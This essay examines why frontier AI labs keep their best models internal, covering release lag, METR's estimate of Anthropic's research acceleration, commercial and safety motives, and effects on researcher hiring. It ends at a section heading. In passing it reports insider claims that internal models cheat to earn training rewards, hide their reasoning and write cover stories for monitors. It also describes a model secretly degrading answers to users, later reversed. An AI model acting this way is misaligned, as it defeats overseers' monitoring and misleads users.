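# Perverse Incentives When AI Labs Keep Their Best Models to Themselves

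## What frontier labs keep inside, and how far ahead it is

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and their staff use those models before anyone else does. Many of the models reach the public weeks or months later. Some go only to organizations the company picks, and some may never be sold. Much of this is ordinary caution, since a new model needs testing before millions of people use it. But the best models now write software and help with research, including research on the next model, so people with access to them have an advantage. That advantage may change the incentives of companies choosing what to sell, researchers choosing where to work, critics who need a company's permission to run a test, and firms whose rivals have better tools.

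### Terms

A *frontier lab* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The main examples are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). An *internal model* is one that a lab's staff use but the public cannot. The *release lag* is the time from when a model enters general use inside a lab to its public release. Outsiders have *early access* when a lab lets them use a model that the public cannot, whether or not the lab later releases it.

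The *access gap* is the difference between what people inside and outside a lab can do with the models available to them. Two researchers may use the same model and still face an access gap if one has a thousand times the computing budget or a version that refuses less. *Model access parity* means that chosen outsiders, such as safety researchers or auditors, can use models about as capable as those that lab staff use.

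*Uplift* is the factor by which a model multiplies a person's or team's output. A programmer who finishes three days' work in one day with a model's help has an uplift of 3. *Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which are then used the same way. A researcher's *outside option* is the best position they could have outside a frontier lab. This option gets worse if good research comes to require a model that only the lab has.

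A *perverse incentive* is a reward that leads people, acting reasonably from their own point of view, to work against the purpose of an arrangement or the wider interest. If a call center pays its staff by the number of calls they finish, even honest, hardworking staff have a reason to hang up on customers with difficult problems, so the customers who most need help get the least.

### Five sources of an access gap

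People inside a lab can be ahead for five different reasons, as two of Anthropic's models illustrate. On June 9, 2026, the company announced Claude Fable 5, the public model, and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos went at first only to members of Project Glasswing, an early-access program for organizations whose software attackers could exploit to catastrophic effect. Anthropic estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It worked with the US government on the rollout.

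The most obvious reason for a gap is that labs don't release some of their models. No one outside Glasswing could buy Mythos, and lab staff also have models that no customer has. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published a chart of the company's models over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, identified three points at the end of the chart as internal models from August, September and November 2026, none of them public. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a similar chart that included one unreleased model, from November.

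With release lag, the public still gets the model, but later. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) says that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their companies before release. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model, still months from release, with gold-medal-level results on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. Labs use this time for safety testing and refinement, which Delaney and Acharya thought was good. They also saw a commercial motive for a lab to keep its best research tools from competitors.

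Even after a model is released, safeguards can leave a gap between what lab staff and the public can do with it. The public version of a powerful model is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and it usually also has classifiers, separate programs that block conversations on risky subjects. When outside researchers tried Fable in mid-2026, some got refusals on anything to do with pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) or unusual model designs, even for toy models. Another used about two million tokens (word fragments) working on small experimental models without being blocked. Lab staff often work under looser controls. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, told *Fortune* that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Without these safeguards, staff avoid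 having requests wrongly refused but are exposed to whatever the safeguards would have caught.

Cost and rate limits (caps on how much a customer can use in a given period) matter because much of a model's value now comes from running many copies for a long time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's guess that AI companies use their own models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. The figure comes from a social media remark and can't support a calculation, but it is hard to dispute that the companies use more. A university group with a Fable subscription does not, in any practical sense, have the same tool as an Anthropic team with a cluster of chips. Well-funded outsiders could close this part of the gap if labs sold their internal models at cost, but money does not help when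 a model is not for sale.

The remaining source of the labs' internal lead is better tuning. Lab staff can fine-tune a model by training it further on examples of the work they want done. They can also apply more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, or build software that lets it use tools and check its own work. Delaney and Acharya described an early example, "Gemini for Google", an internal coding assistant that Google trained on its own data for its engineers. How much outsiders lose depends on their work. A programmer elsewhere would probably benefit from the tuning that labs already do for code. A policy analyst would benefit less, even after joining the lab, because few people have tuned a model for policy analysis.

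Most published figures on the gap compare test scores, which reflect non-release and release lag far better than other kinds of gap, such as restricted access. For example, on Anthropic's own capability index, the public Fable 5.2 scores 179.4, and the restricted Mythos 5.2 scores 177.1 in the document that accompanied its release. The two figures may come from slightly different versions of the index, but even so, it would be hard to tell from them that access to one of the models is restricted.

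### What METR found at Anthropic

The closest look outsiders have had at a lab's internal models is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and development, not the size of the access gap. But doing so required putting scores for internal and public models on one chart.

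METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They conducted about fifteen interviews with staff and had internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze the data. According to METR, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic also shared its own analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to its unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

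METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The measurement behind this uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Epoch's original index combines results from 59 benchmarks, which are standard tests such as sets of math problems or programming tasks, and reports scores for 264 models. It uses item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams, to estimate the test difficulties and model abilities that best fit all the results together. A model can therefore have a score even if nobody has run it on every test. The way to detect acceleration is to fit one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another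 to the scores after it, then divide the later slope by the earlier one.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models have advanced 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was more confident that growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

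Someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz thought that argument tenable until METR added the internal models to the chart. The additional internal models raised an earlier Anthropic estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, redraws the chart in several ways and takes a middle position, that a substantial jump with Mythos followed by a slope about 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. On either reading the pace has picked up, and outsiders had weaker evidence of it. The AI forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

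Insiders had better information, but they were also unsure. Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

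### From points to months

METR's ratio describes how fast Anthropic is moving. In *If it's not safe for the public*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong on November 24, 2026, Jacob Brinton used METR's chart to estimate how far insiders were ahead of the public. METR had dated each internal version by the day when most Anthropic employees could use it, which is close to the definition of the start of a release lag. Brinton compared the internal and public scores for every day from late February, when staff got an early version of Mythos Preview, to late September. The average gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for the period when Anthropic had rolled Fable back.

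The gap varies around this average. It jumps when staff get a new model, stays there while the public waits, and shrinks at the next release. Staff had an early version of Mythos from late February and the public got Fable 5 in June, so if Fable 5 counts as the public counterpart, the public waited about three and a half months.

Five points means little to anyone who does not follow the index. A more intuitive measure is how long progress takes to cover them, and the conversion is a single division:

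lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ yearly rise in points

The difficulty is the yearly rise, because the rate most people quote comes from Epoch's index, while Brinton's 5 points are on Anthropic's. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reference page on the method, describes Anthropic's version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It has little overlap with Epoch's public data, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, more than five points below its 179.4 on Anthropic's index. This may be partly because Anthropic optimizes more heavily for its own tests, which *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview jump, treats as a serious possibility.

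A constant offset between the two scales doesn't affect the gap, because the gap is one score minus another and the offset cancels out. But a point does need to be about the same size on both scales, and comparing yearly trends gives a rough check. dprkay reads the current trend on METR's chart as 29 points a year. Dividing that by METR's factor of 1.9 gives a little over 15 points a year for the period before October 2025. On its own index, Epoch AI found a rise of about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from about 8 before, and its September 2026 update gives about 14. So a point seems to be about the same size on both scales. The match is loose, since Epoch follows the best model from any company and METR's slope follows Anthropic alone, but it is close enough to estimate the gap in months, though not in days.

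| Gap on Anthropic's index | At 14 points a year | At 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65 points (smallest gaps on METR's chart, dprkay) | 1.4 months | 3 weeks |
| 5 points (average, late February to late September 2026, Brinton) | 4.3 months | 2.1 months |
| 6.9 points (early December 2026, Lifland) | 5.9 months | 3.0 months |

The last row comes from *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026). Lifland took an unreleased Anthropic model's score of 186.3 from Kaplan's post and compared it with Fable 5.2's 179.4. Lifland then compared the difference to the jump between two recent public models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

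At its recent pace, Anthropic gains 5 points in about two months, so the right-hand column is the better estimate of how long ago insiders had models as capable as the public's current ones. The left-hand column shows how long the same gain would have taken at the older, industry-wide pace. With METR's all-developer ratio of 1.4, the yearly rise would be about 20 points and Brinton's gap about three months. The inputs are too uncertain to estimate the average gap more precisely than two to four months.

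### Why a constant lag becomes a bigger gap

Turning the formula around gives the gap that a fixed lag produces:

gap in points = yearly rise × lag in months ÷ 12

Suppose a lab always releases its models three months after its staff get them. If its models improve by 14 points a year, the public is 3.5 points behind. At 28 points a year the public is 7 points behind, and at 56 it would be 14 points behind, even though the lab's release policy hasn't changed. To keep the gap constant, the lab would have to halve its release lag each time its rate of progress doubled. That is awkward, because more capable models presumably need more safety testing.

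The labs' lead is easier to picture in terms of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Delaney and Acharya reported in August 2025 that time horizons were doubling roughly every seven months. METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If public models lag internal ones by three months, insiders could hand over tasks about 1.35 times as long as the public could at the slower pace, and nearly 1.8 times as long at the faster pace.

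The lag between labs' internal and public models may stay short and hardly change while the difference in their capabilities doubles. People can therefore disagree about whether the gap is growing and both be right, because some measure it in months and others in capabilities.

### What the gap is worth in work

Incentives depend on how much more an insider gets done, which index points and task lengths measure only indirectly. The evidence on this is weaker, and much of it comes from the labs themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company produced eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as it had earlier. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Counts of AI agents' work per day of human work have a similar weakness. They can include work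 that nobody would have paid a person to do, and a team can multiply its agents' hours without reaching its next result much sooner.

Staff estimates can overstate how much AI speeds up a project. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines a reported fourfold gain. On one straightforward reading, the figure means Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The author found that very unlikely. A person can honestly report doing four times as much of some tasks while the whole project speeds up much less, because the remaining tasks limit its speed.

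Work inside the labs also looks harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths predicted from models' index scores with those OpenAI and Google reported from their own staff's real use. At an 80% success rate, the predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The task length OpenAI reported also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations had implied. These results are a strong reason not to read a gap in index scores directly as a gap in output. They don't eliminate the access gap, though, because messy work presumably holds back the public model as well as the internal one.

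The large numbers in this debate are projections. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models how AI might speed up AI research, and the table shows what its projections imply for outsiders whose models are three or six months old. The figures are uplift factors for software research and development, and the outsider figures in the top row are guesses.

| Date in the projection | Inside the lab | Outside, three-month lag | Outside, six-month lag |
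|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 (AI automates coding) | 2.8 | 2 | 1.5 |
| February 2029 (AI outperforms top experts) | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 (superintelligence) | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

With a constant three-month lag, insiders are projected to be only 1.4 times as productive as outsiders in June 2028, but nine times as productive in February 2029 and twenty times in May 2029. This gap grows only because the projection assumes that progress speeds up further progress.

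These projections probably overstate the gap for most outsiders. They concern software research, where AI helps most, while many people outside the labs work on auditing, policy or conceptual questions, where any model helps less and having an older one matters less. The numbers also depend on a feedback loop that may run into bottlenecks. However, the projected dates may be too late. A commenter under Lifland's post converted the score of Anthropic's November model to Epoch's scale, got about 180, and noted that the AI Futures threshold for automated coding is 183, one or two months away at the current pace. That estimate depends on the offset between the two indexes staying constant, which nobody has shown.

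### The view that the gap is small

There is a reasonable argument that the gap between internal and public models doesn't matter much yet. Before Mythos, each model was only modestly better than the last, so a researcher who had to use the best public model for a few weeks lost little. dprkay noticed that two of the internal versions on METR's chart have the same dates as public models and are only 1.6 to 1.7 points above them, which is about three weeks of progress at the current rate. dprkay took these to be different saved versions of the same underlying model. If that is typical, insiders have a slightly better version of the model everyone else is about to get.

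The sceptic can add that the index may overrate Anthropic's models, that Naam's comparison lowers all such scores, and that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November when it could have held it back. Another commenter under Lifland's post thought the December gap simply followed the existing trend.

I would not dismiss any of that, but the three-week figure describes the low points of the sawtooth.

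Brinton's average is about three times as large because it also includes the high points, such as the months when staff had Mythos and the public had nothing like it. The trend is also twice as steep as before, so being on trend is little comfort.

All these figures come from one company. OpenAI's chart includes an unreleased model, but it plots pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning teaches it to do useful work. As Kaplan stressed, loss does not depend on that later stage, so it cannot show a gap in what people can do with the models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. None of these is the gap between internal and public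 models. For now, outsiders have to work out that gap from charts that a lab chooses to publish, as Lifland did on December 4, when it was 6.9 points and the public model in the comparison was about a month old.

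## Why a lab may gain by withholding its best model

How long a gap like December's lasts depends on a decision that a lab makes again with every model. It can sell the model to everyone, sell it to a few organizations, or keep it for its own staff. General release brings in money, teaches the lab how people use the model and where it fails, and reassures investors. It also has costs. The lab must build safeguards, put staff on the launch, and run the model on chips that its researchers want too. Criminals may misuse the model, rivals may copy it or use it in their own research, and governments may react badly. From the lab's point of view, release pays when

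revenue + user feedback + investor confidence > safeguards and staff time + computing capacity + misuse + help to rivals + political reaction

Each term is the difference between releasing the model and only using it internally. Selling access doesn't stop staff from using the model, so the value of internal use appears on neither side. But release does take chips and staff time away from the lab's own research, and it reduces the lab's lead over rivals.

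Those losses grow as AI does more of the research, and Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to its models. The lab then gives up more progress for every hour of chip time it gives to customers and every week its engineers spend on a launch. A rival that buys access also gets more help with its own research. But revenue grows too, because customers pay more for a better model, so we can't tell from the inequality alone which side will be larger.

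Computing capacity is the easiest cost to quantify. Podcast Alpha's *Anthropic is Winning*, which draws on an interview with the company's finance chief, reports that Anthropic meets daily to decide which customers and which research get its computing power. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) suggested that \$100,000 of computing might do AI research worth \$1,000,000 in salaries. For comparison, Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks* reports an 85% margin from Anthropic's filing to list its shares. If that is the gross margin on serving customers, \$100,000 of computing brings in about \$670,000 in sales.

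The chips should go to research if those numbers are right. But the researcher's figure was an illustration, and the first chips a lab gives its researchers are worth more than the last, because researchers run the best experiments first. A lab acting on this logic would shift chips toward research until an extra chip was worth about as much in either use, without cutting customers off.

### Patel's argument

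In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (December 2, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the incentive to withhold will grow much stronger as AI speeds up AI research, because the leading lab will lose more and gain less by releasing its best model.

Much of the expense of a public release goes to work that research doesn't need. A public model needs classifiers, interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud companies, and legal and press work. It also needs extra training for customers' tasks, such as designing slides, which a model used to build other models doesn't need to do well. This work delays the next model. Patel therefore expects the release lag to lengthen, which would widen the gap further.

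Releasing models also carries a growing political risk. Patel guesses that AI will be able to do some white-collar jobs from end to end in a year or two. Each release might then threaten another group of workers, and the lab might fear a backlash from the public or the government. It could avoid most of that backlash by improving its models without releasing them.

Patel argues that a company would earn far more in the long run by being first to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) than by selling somewhat more of what it has today. He expects labs will eventually no longer need customers to keep operating. He therefore proposes a rule tying a lab's internal use of a model to its public release.

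Parts of the argument are weaker than others. The models that speed up research can also write classifiers and interface code, so preparing a release should take less work too, though negotiations with cloud companies may not. The benefits of release are also rising fast in dollars, and are falling only relative to a hoped-for prize. That comparison gives a company reason to withhold a model only if its leaders believe that superintelligence is close and that arriving first matters a great deal, as some plainly do.

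### An investor's estimates

Patel's evidence that labs are already shifting toward internal use of their models comes from a leaked letter by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness. Aschenbrenner estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026, and that more than 70% of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments or its own use of Claude. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

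When Anthropic accounted for 10% of Claude use, it used one unit for every nine that customers used. Now that it accounts for a third, it uses one for every two. Its use relative to customers' has grown at least four and a half times within months.

Both numbers are an investor's estimates. Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* that the letter describes a bet on Anthropic and forecasts superintelligence for 2028. The investor wants Anthropic to look like a company on its way to superintelligence. The fund had also just lost 65% in a quarter, although it was still up 88.5% for the year through September. The proper check on the second estimate is Anthropic's published snapshot of how it allocates computing power.

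Even if the estimates are right, the 70% figure is weak evidence for Patel's account, because any lab has to train a model before it can sell it. The growth in internal use fits that account better, but it would also fit a company that serves every customer it can find and has discovered more uses for its own product.

### Why labs keep releasing

The clearest reason for a lab to release its best model is money. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had revenue of \$17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has committed to spend \$895.4 billion on computing. At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue. The company can't meet them without selling much more than it does now, and since its listing it has also had to answer to public shareholders.

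Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, points out in *35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do* that labs recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, while the model is still among the best available. Then competitors catch up and margins shrink. Ball adds that investors are paying for data centers on the assumption that labs can sell to the whole world. A lab that sold only to a hundred approved companies would not need data centers that large.

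Revenue also pays for research. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' combined revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026, and notes that this revenue buys more computing power. A lab that stopped selling so that it could improve its models faster might soon have fewer chips for that work. Labs also know much less about drug design or banking than their customers in those fields do. One frontier-lab researcher told Field and colleagues that this gives labs a vast incentive to trade with the rest of the world instead of trying to automate everything themselves.

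All of this argues strongly against leaving the market, but less strongly against withholding only the best model. Anthropic had \$134 billion in cash when it filed to go public, equal to about two years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, and it keeps selling its existing models while a new one stays internal.

A lab loses customers quickly when its public models fall behind those of its rivals. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes how many insiders moved back to OpenAI's coding tools after OpenAI caught up with Anthropic's public models in mid-2026. But to keep its customers, a lab only has to match the best model its rivals *sell*. If every lab holds its best model back, none of them loses customers by doing so.

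A lab can also sell part of a model's capabilities. Another researcher in the interview study expected labs to keep their largest models to themselves and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate them, a process called distillation. This saves computing power and stops rivals from distilling the large model themselves. A lab that withholds its best model will therefore most likely still release new models constantly.

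### What researchers expected

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues asked 25 researchers whether labs would release models capable of AI research or keep them internal. Of the 20 who addressed the question clearly, ten expected labs to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would vary by company. By a broader count, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for themselves.

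The interviewees' reasons closely match the terms of the inequality. Competitive advantage came up as a reason to withhold in 12 interviews, limited computing power in 10, and the risk of capabilities spreading in 6. Financial pressure came up as a reason to release in 10. One startup founder thought people overestimate the chance of secrecy, because labs have to raise billions every year and investors want to see growth.

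These are informed opinions from a small, self-selected group. Most of the 182 people invited did not take part, a single author developed the list of reasons, and Claude sorted the answers into categories. The interviews took place before Mythos existed. In seven of them, researchers suggested that governments might step in to stop labs from keeping such models to themselves, but the US government's first big intervention, in June 2026, instead took models away from the public.

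### Recruitment as a motive

More researchers may want to join a lab if only its employees can use its best model. People have long suspected labs of restricting access partly for this reason. Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) reported the suggestion in *Labs should give deeper model access to independent safety researchers*, but doubted that the effect was real or more than trivial. He was writing about deep access for safety researchers, such as versions of a model without refusals or permission to fine-tune it, not general release. He found it more credible that labs restrict access because they dislike headlines about researchers getting a model to do frightening things.

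His doubt still seems right for general release. No lab would give up billions in sales to make its job offers a little more attractive. Recruitment could matter more in the small decisions he had in mind. Giving twenty outside researchers access to an internal model earns almost nothing and takes some staff time, so even a slight wish to hire them could lead a lab to refuse. There is no direct evidence that this has happened, but exclusive access can attract researchers whether or not the lab intends it to.

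### The hidden limits on Fable 5

There is more evidence for the suspicion that labs want to hold rivals back. In June 2026, Anthropic limited what its own customers could do and explained why in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published at their launch on June 9.

According to the original version, Anthropic had added measures to make Claude less effective at frontier model development. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, reproduced the passage the next day. The passage's examples were building pretraining systems, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Fable openly handed risky cybersecurity and biology requests to a weaker model, but it would still answer requests about AI development, less well and without the user knowing. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

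The secrecy caused most of the anger. A researcher who gets a refusal can use another model, but one who unknowingly gets a worse answer may blame the experiment. Ball called the approach "shockingly hostile", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic admits "wrong tradeoff" after invisibly throttling rival AI researchers*. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described it as the damaging part of the launch's safety story.

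Within two days, Anthropic apologized and promised to make the limits visible, with flagged requests going to the older Opus 4.8. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it said in a statement that Willison quotes. The system card's changelog for June 11 records the revision. In Claude's apps, Anthropic now tells users which model handled their request. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they choose the automatic switch to a weaker model.

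The limits stayed, though Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop them. Anthropic says it worries about speeding up AI development as a whole, and in particular about helping developers whose models pose similar risks but who may lack comparable safeguards. Its terms already forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models. Anthropic argues that a technical limit avoids "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

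This safety argument is coherent, but a company that wanted to slow its competitors could make the same one. Anthropic's own research also speeds up the field, which the argument justifies only if Anthropic is more careful than the other labs, and each of them could claim the same about itself. Limiting help with pretraining systems and chip design is consistent with either motive, because both dangerous and ordinary competitors would need that help. Anthropic designed the limits to be narrow, but it admitted putting broad coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner, which may explain why some people working on toy models met refusals.

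### Safety reasons for withholding

Some staff want labs to withhold models for safety reasons unrelated to market share. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believe the newest internal models can be safely released. The models have become better at cheating to earn rewards in training, and some hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous, so readers can't check the details. Still, some insiders want to stop training new models entirely, which is unlikely to help their employers.

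Anthropic says in the system card that making Fable 5 generally available gave a misbehaving model two new ways to cause harm, by undermining research at other AI developers or decisions inside major governments. It still rated the overall risk from misaligned models as very low.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

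Governments can override a lab's decision about whether to release a model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, describes these events and a June executive order that asks labs to show the government their top models up to 30 days before release.

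Whatever its merits, the intervention raised the expected cost of releasing a model, because a lab may now lose several weeks of sales in a short selling season. It may also have created a perverse incentive to withhold models, because a check triggered by a planned release places fewer requirements on a lab that plans none.

### Caution and advantage look alike

In response to the claim that a model is too dangerous to sell, Patel argues that if a lab can't trust its monitoring to protect the public, it certainly can't trust that model to build a more powerful successor. He compares this to leaving a dangerous dog at home with the baby because taking it to the park would be too risky. Anthropic partly agrees, with a spokesperson telling Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills also reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including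 a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Patel's reply works against some safety reasons for withholding a model but not others. A model that does exactly what its users ask is riskier in public hands, because a few among millions of strangers will ask for help with a weapon, while a lab's vetted staff almost certainly won't. It is sensible to keep such a model inside the lab and use it for research. But a model that deceives the people in charge of it is at least as dangerous inside the lab, where it can affect the training of its successors. Anthropic's stated reason for pausing release, weak misuse filters, concerns the risk from users. The fears that Mills reports are mostly about deception, so they count against internal use too.

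Outsiders usually can't tell a cautious lab from a greedy one. Either would keep the model inside, cite its dangers, and decline to publish details that might help attackers or competitors. Labs can also profit from warning about the danger. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026), who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, accepts that people can reasonably suspect AI companies of marketing or of trying to shape regulation in their favor. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, goes further and calls the alarm over Mythos a publicity routine. He compares it to 2019, when OpenAI staff who later led Anthropic called the small model GPT-2 too dangerous to release. Publicity explains delay better than permanent withholding, since it is worth most to a company that eventually sells the product.

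A lab's safety and commercial motives for withholding a model may not be separate. An executive can sincerely worry about misuse and also know that a delay helps the research team. The commercial interest can influence the decision without anyone lying, if people are less likely to challenge an argument for waiting when waiting is also profitable.

The best evidence of caution is a restriction that reduces the lab's own advantage. Anthropic's delay to pretraining and its 14-day wait before research use both do this. Its pause on general release is harder to interpret, because the wait inside the company ends after two weeks while the public's wait has no fixed end. The same announcement that slowed Anthropic down could therefore also leave outsiders further behind.

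## How exclusive access can pull researchers into a few firms

When a lab's internal model gets further ahead of its public one, an outside researcher can wait for the next release or apply for a job at the lab. People joined frontier labs for money, computing power and good colleagues long before any lab had a model worth withholding. Exclusive access gives them another reason to join, and labor economics offers a way to estimate how strong that reason is.

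Compare a year at a frontier lab with a year at a university or a nonprofit. The lab usually pays more, and its internal model lets the researcher get more done. In return, the researcher gives up some freedom to choose questions, publish answers and criticize the employer. Joining makes sense when

gain in pay + value of extra output > value of independence

Each term is a yearly sum of money, and the last two depend on the researcher's preferences. Two researchers with identical offers can reasonably choose differently if one would give up \$50,000 a year to stay independent and the other would give up \$500,000.

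In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, the academics Chandar and Frazier (2026) describe choosing independence. They knew roughly what they were turning down, and cite OpenAI's figure that its median researcher's AI agents do 3.1 days of work for each day of human labor. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that top researchers should not have to choose "between independence and relevance".

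### Compensating differentials

Employers often have to pay more for unpleasant work. Adam Smith's example was the public hangman. Economists call the extra pay a *compensating differential*, and the same reasoning explains why people accept less pay for work they enjoy. *The Equilibrium Approach to Labor Markets* (Sherwin Rosen, 1996) treats this reasoning as a theory of how the market matches workers to jobs.

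*Equalizing wage differentials* (Williams, 2015) describes Rosen's simplest case, where equally productive workers choose between a clean job and a dirty one. For each worker, Z is the extra pay that would make the two jobs equally attractive. Workers take the dirty job if its extra pay is more than their Z. The pay gap settles where the number of people willing to do dirty work equals the number of dirty jobs, and the workers who mind dirt least take those jobs.

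A lab job has an unpleasant feature and a pleasant one, so a researcher's Z is

Z = value of independence − value of extra output

The earlier condition means that a researcher joins the lab when the gain in pay is greater than Z. If the internal model improves and the public one doesn't, Z falls for every researcher who cares about output. The lab can then hire the same people for less, or more people at the same pay.

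The pay gap between labs and universities shows how much researchers value independence only for those who are nearly undecided between the two. Suppose labs pay \$300,000 more than universities. Someone who would have joined for an extra \$50,000 also gets the full \$300,000, so salaries are weak evidence of how much the typical lab researcher valued independence. Access to a lab's best models also changes few minds at first. If it becomes worth \$80,000 a year to everyone, it brings in only the people who would have needed between \$300,000 and \$380,000 extra to join.

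Pay already gave the most sought-after researchers a much stronger reason to move to industry than that. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publications to US Census employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. In 2021 the top 1% in industry earned about \$1.94 million, against \$392,000 for the top 1% in universities, both in 2015 dollars. A professor who has already refused an extra \$1.5 million probably won't move for another \$80,000.

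### What biologists gave up to publish

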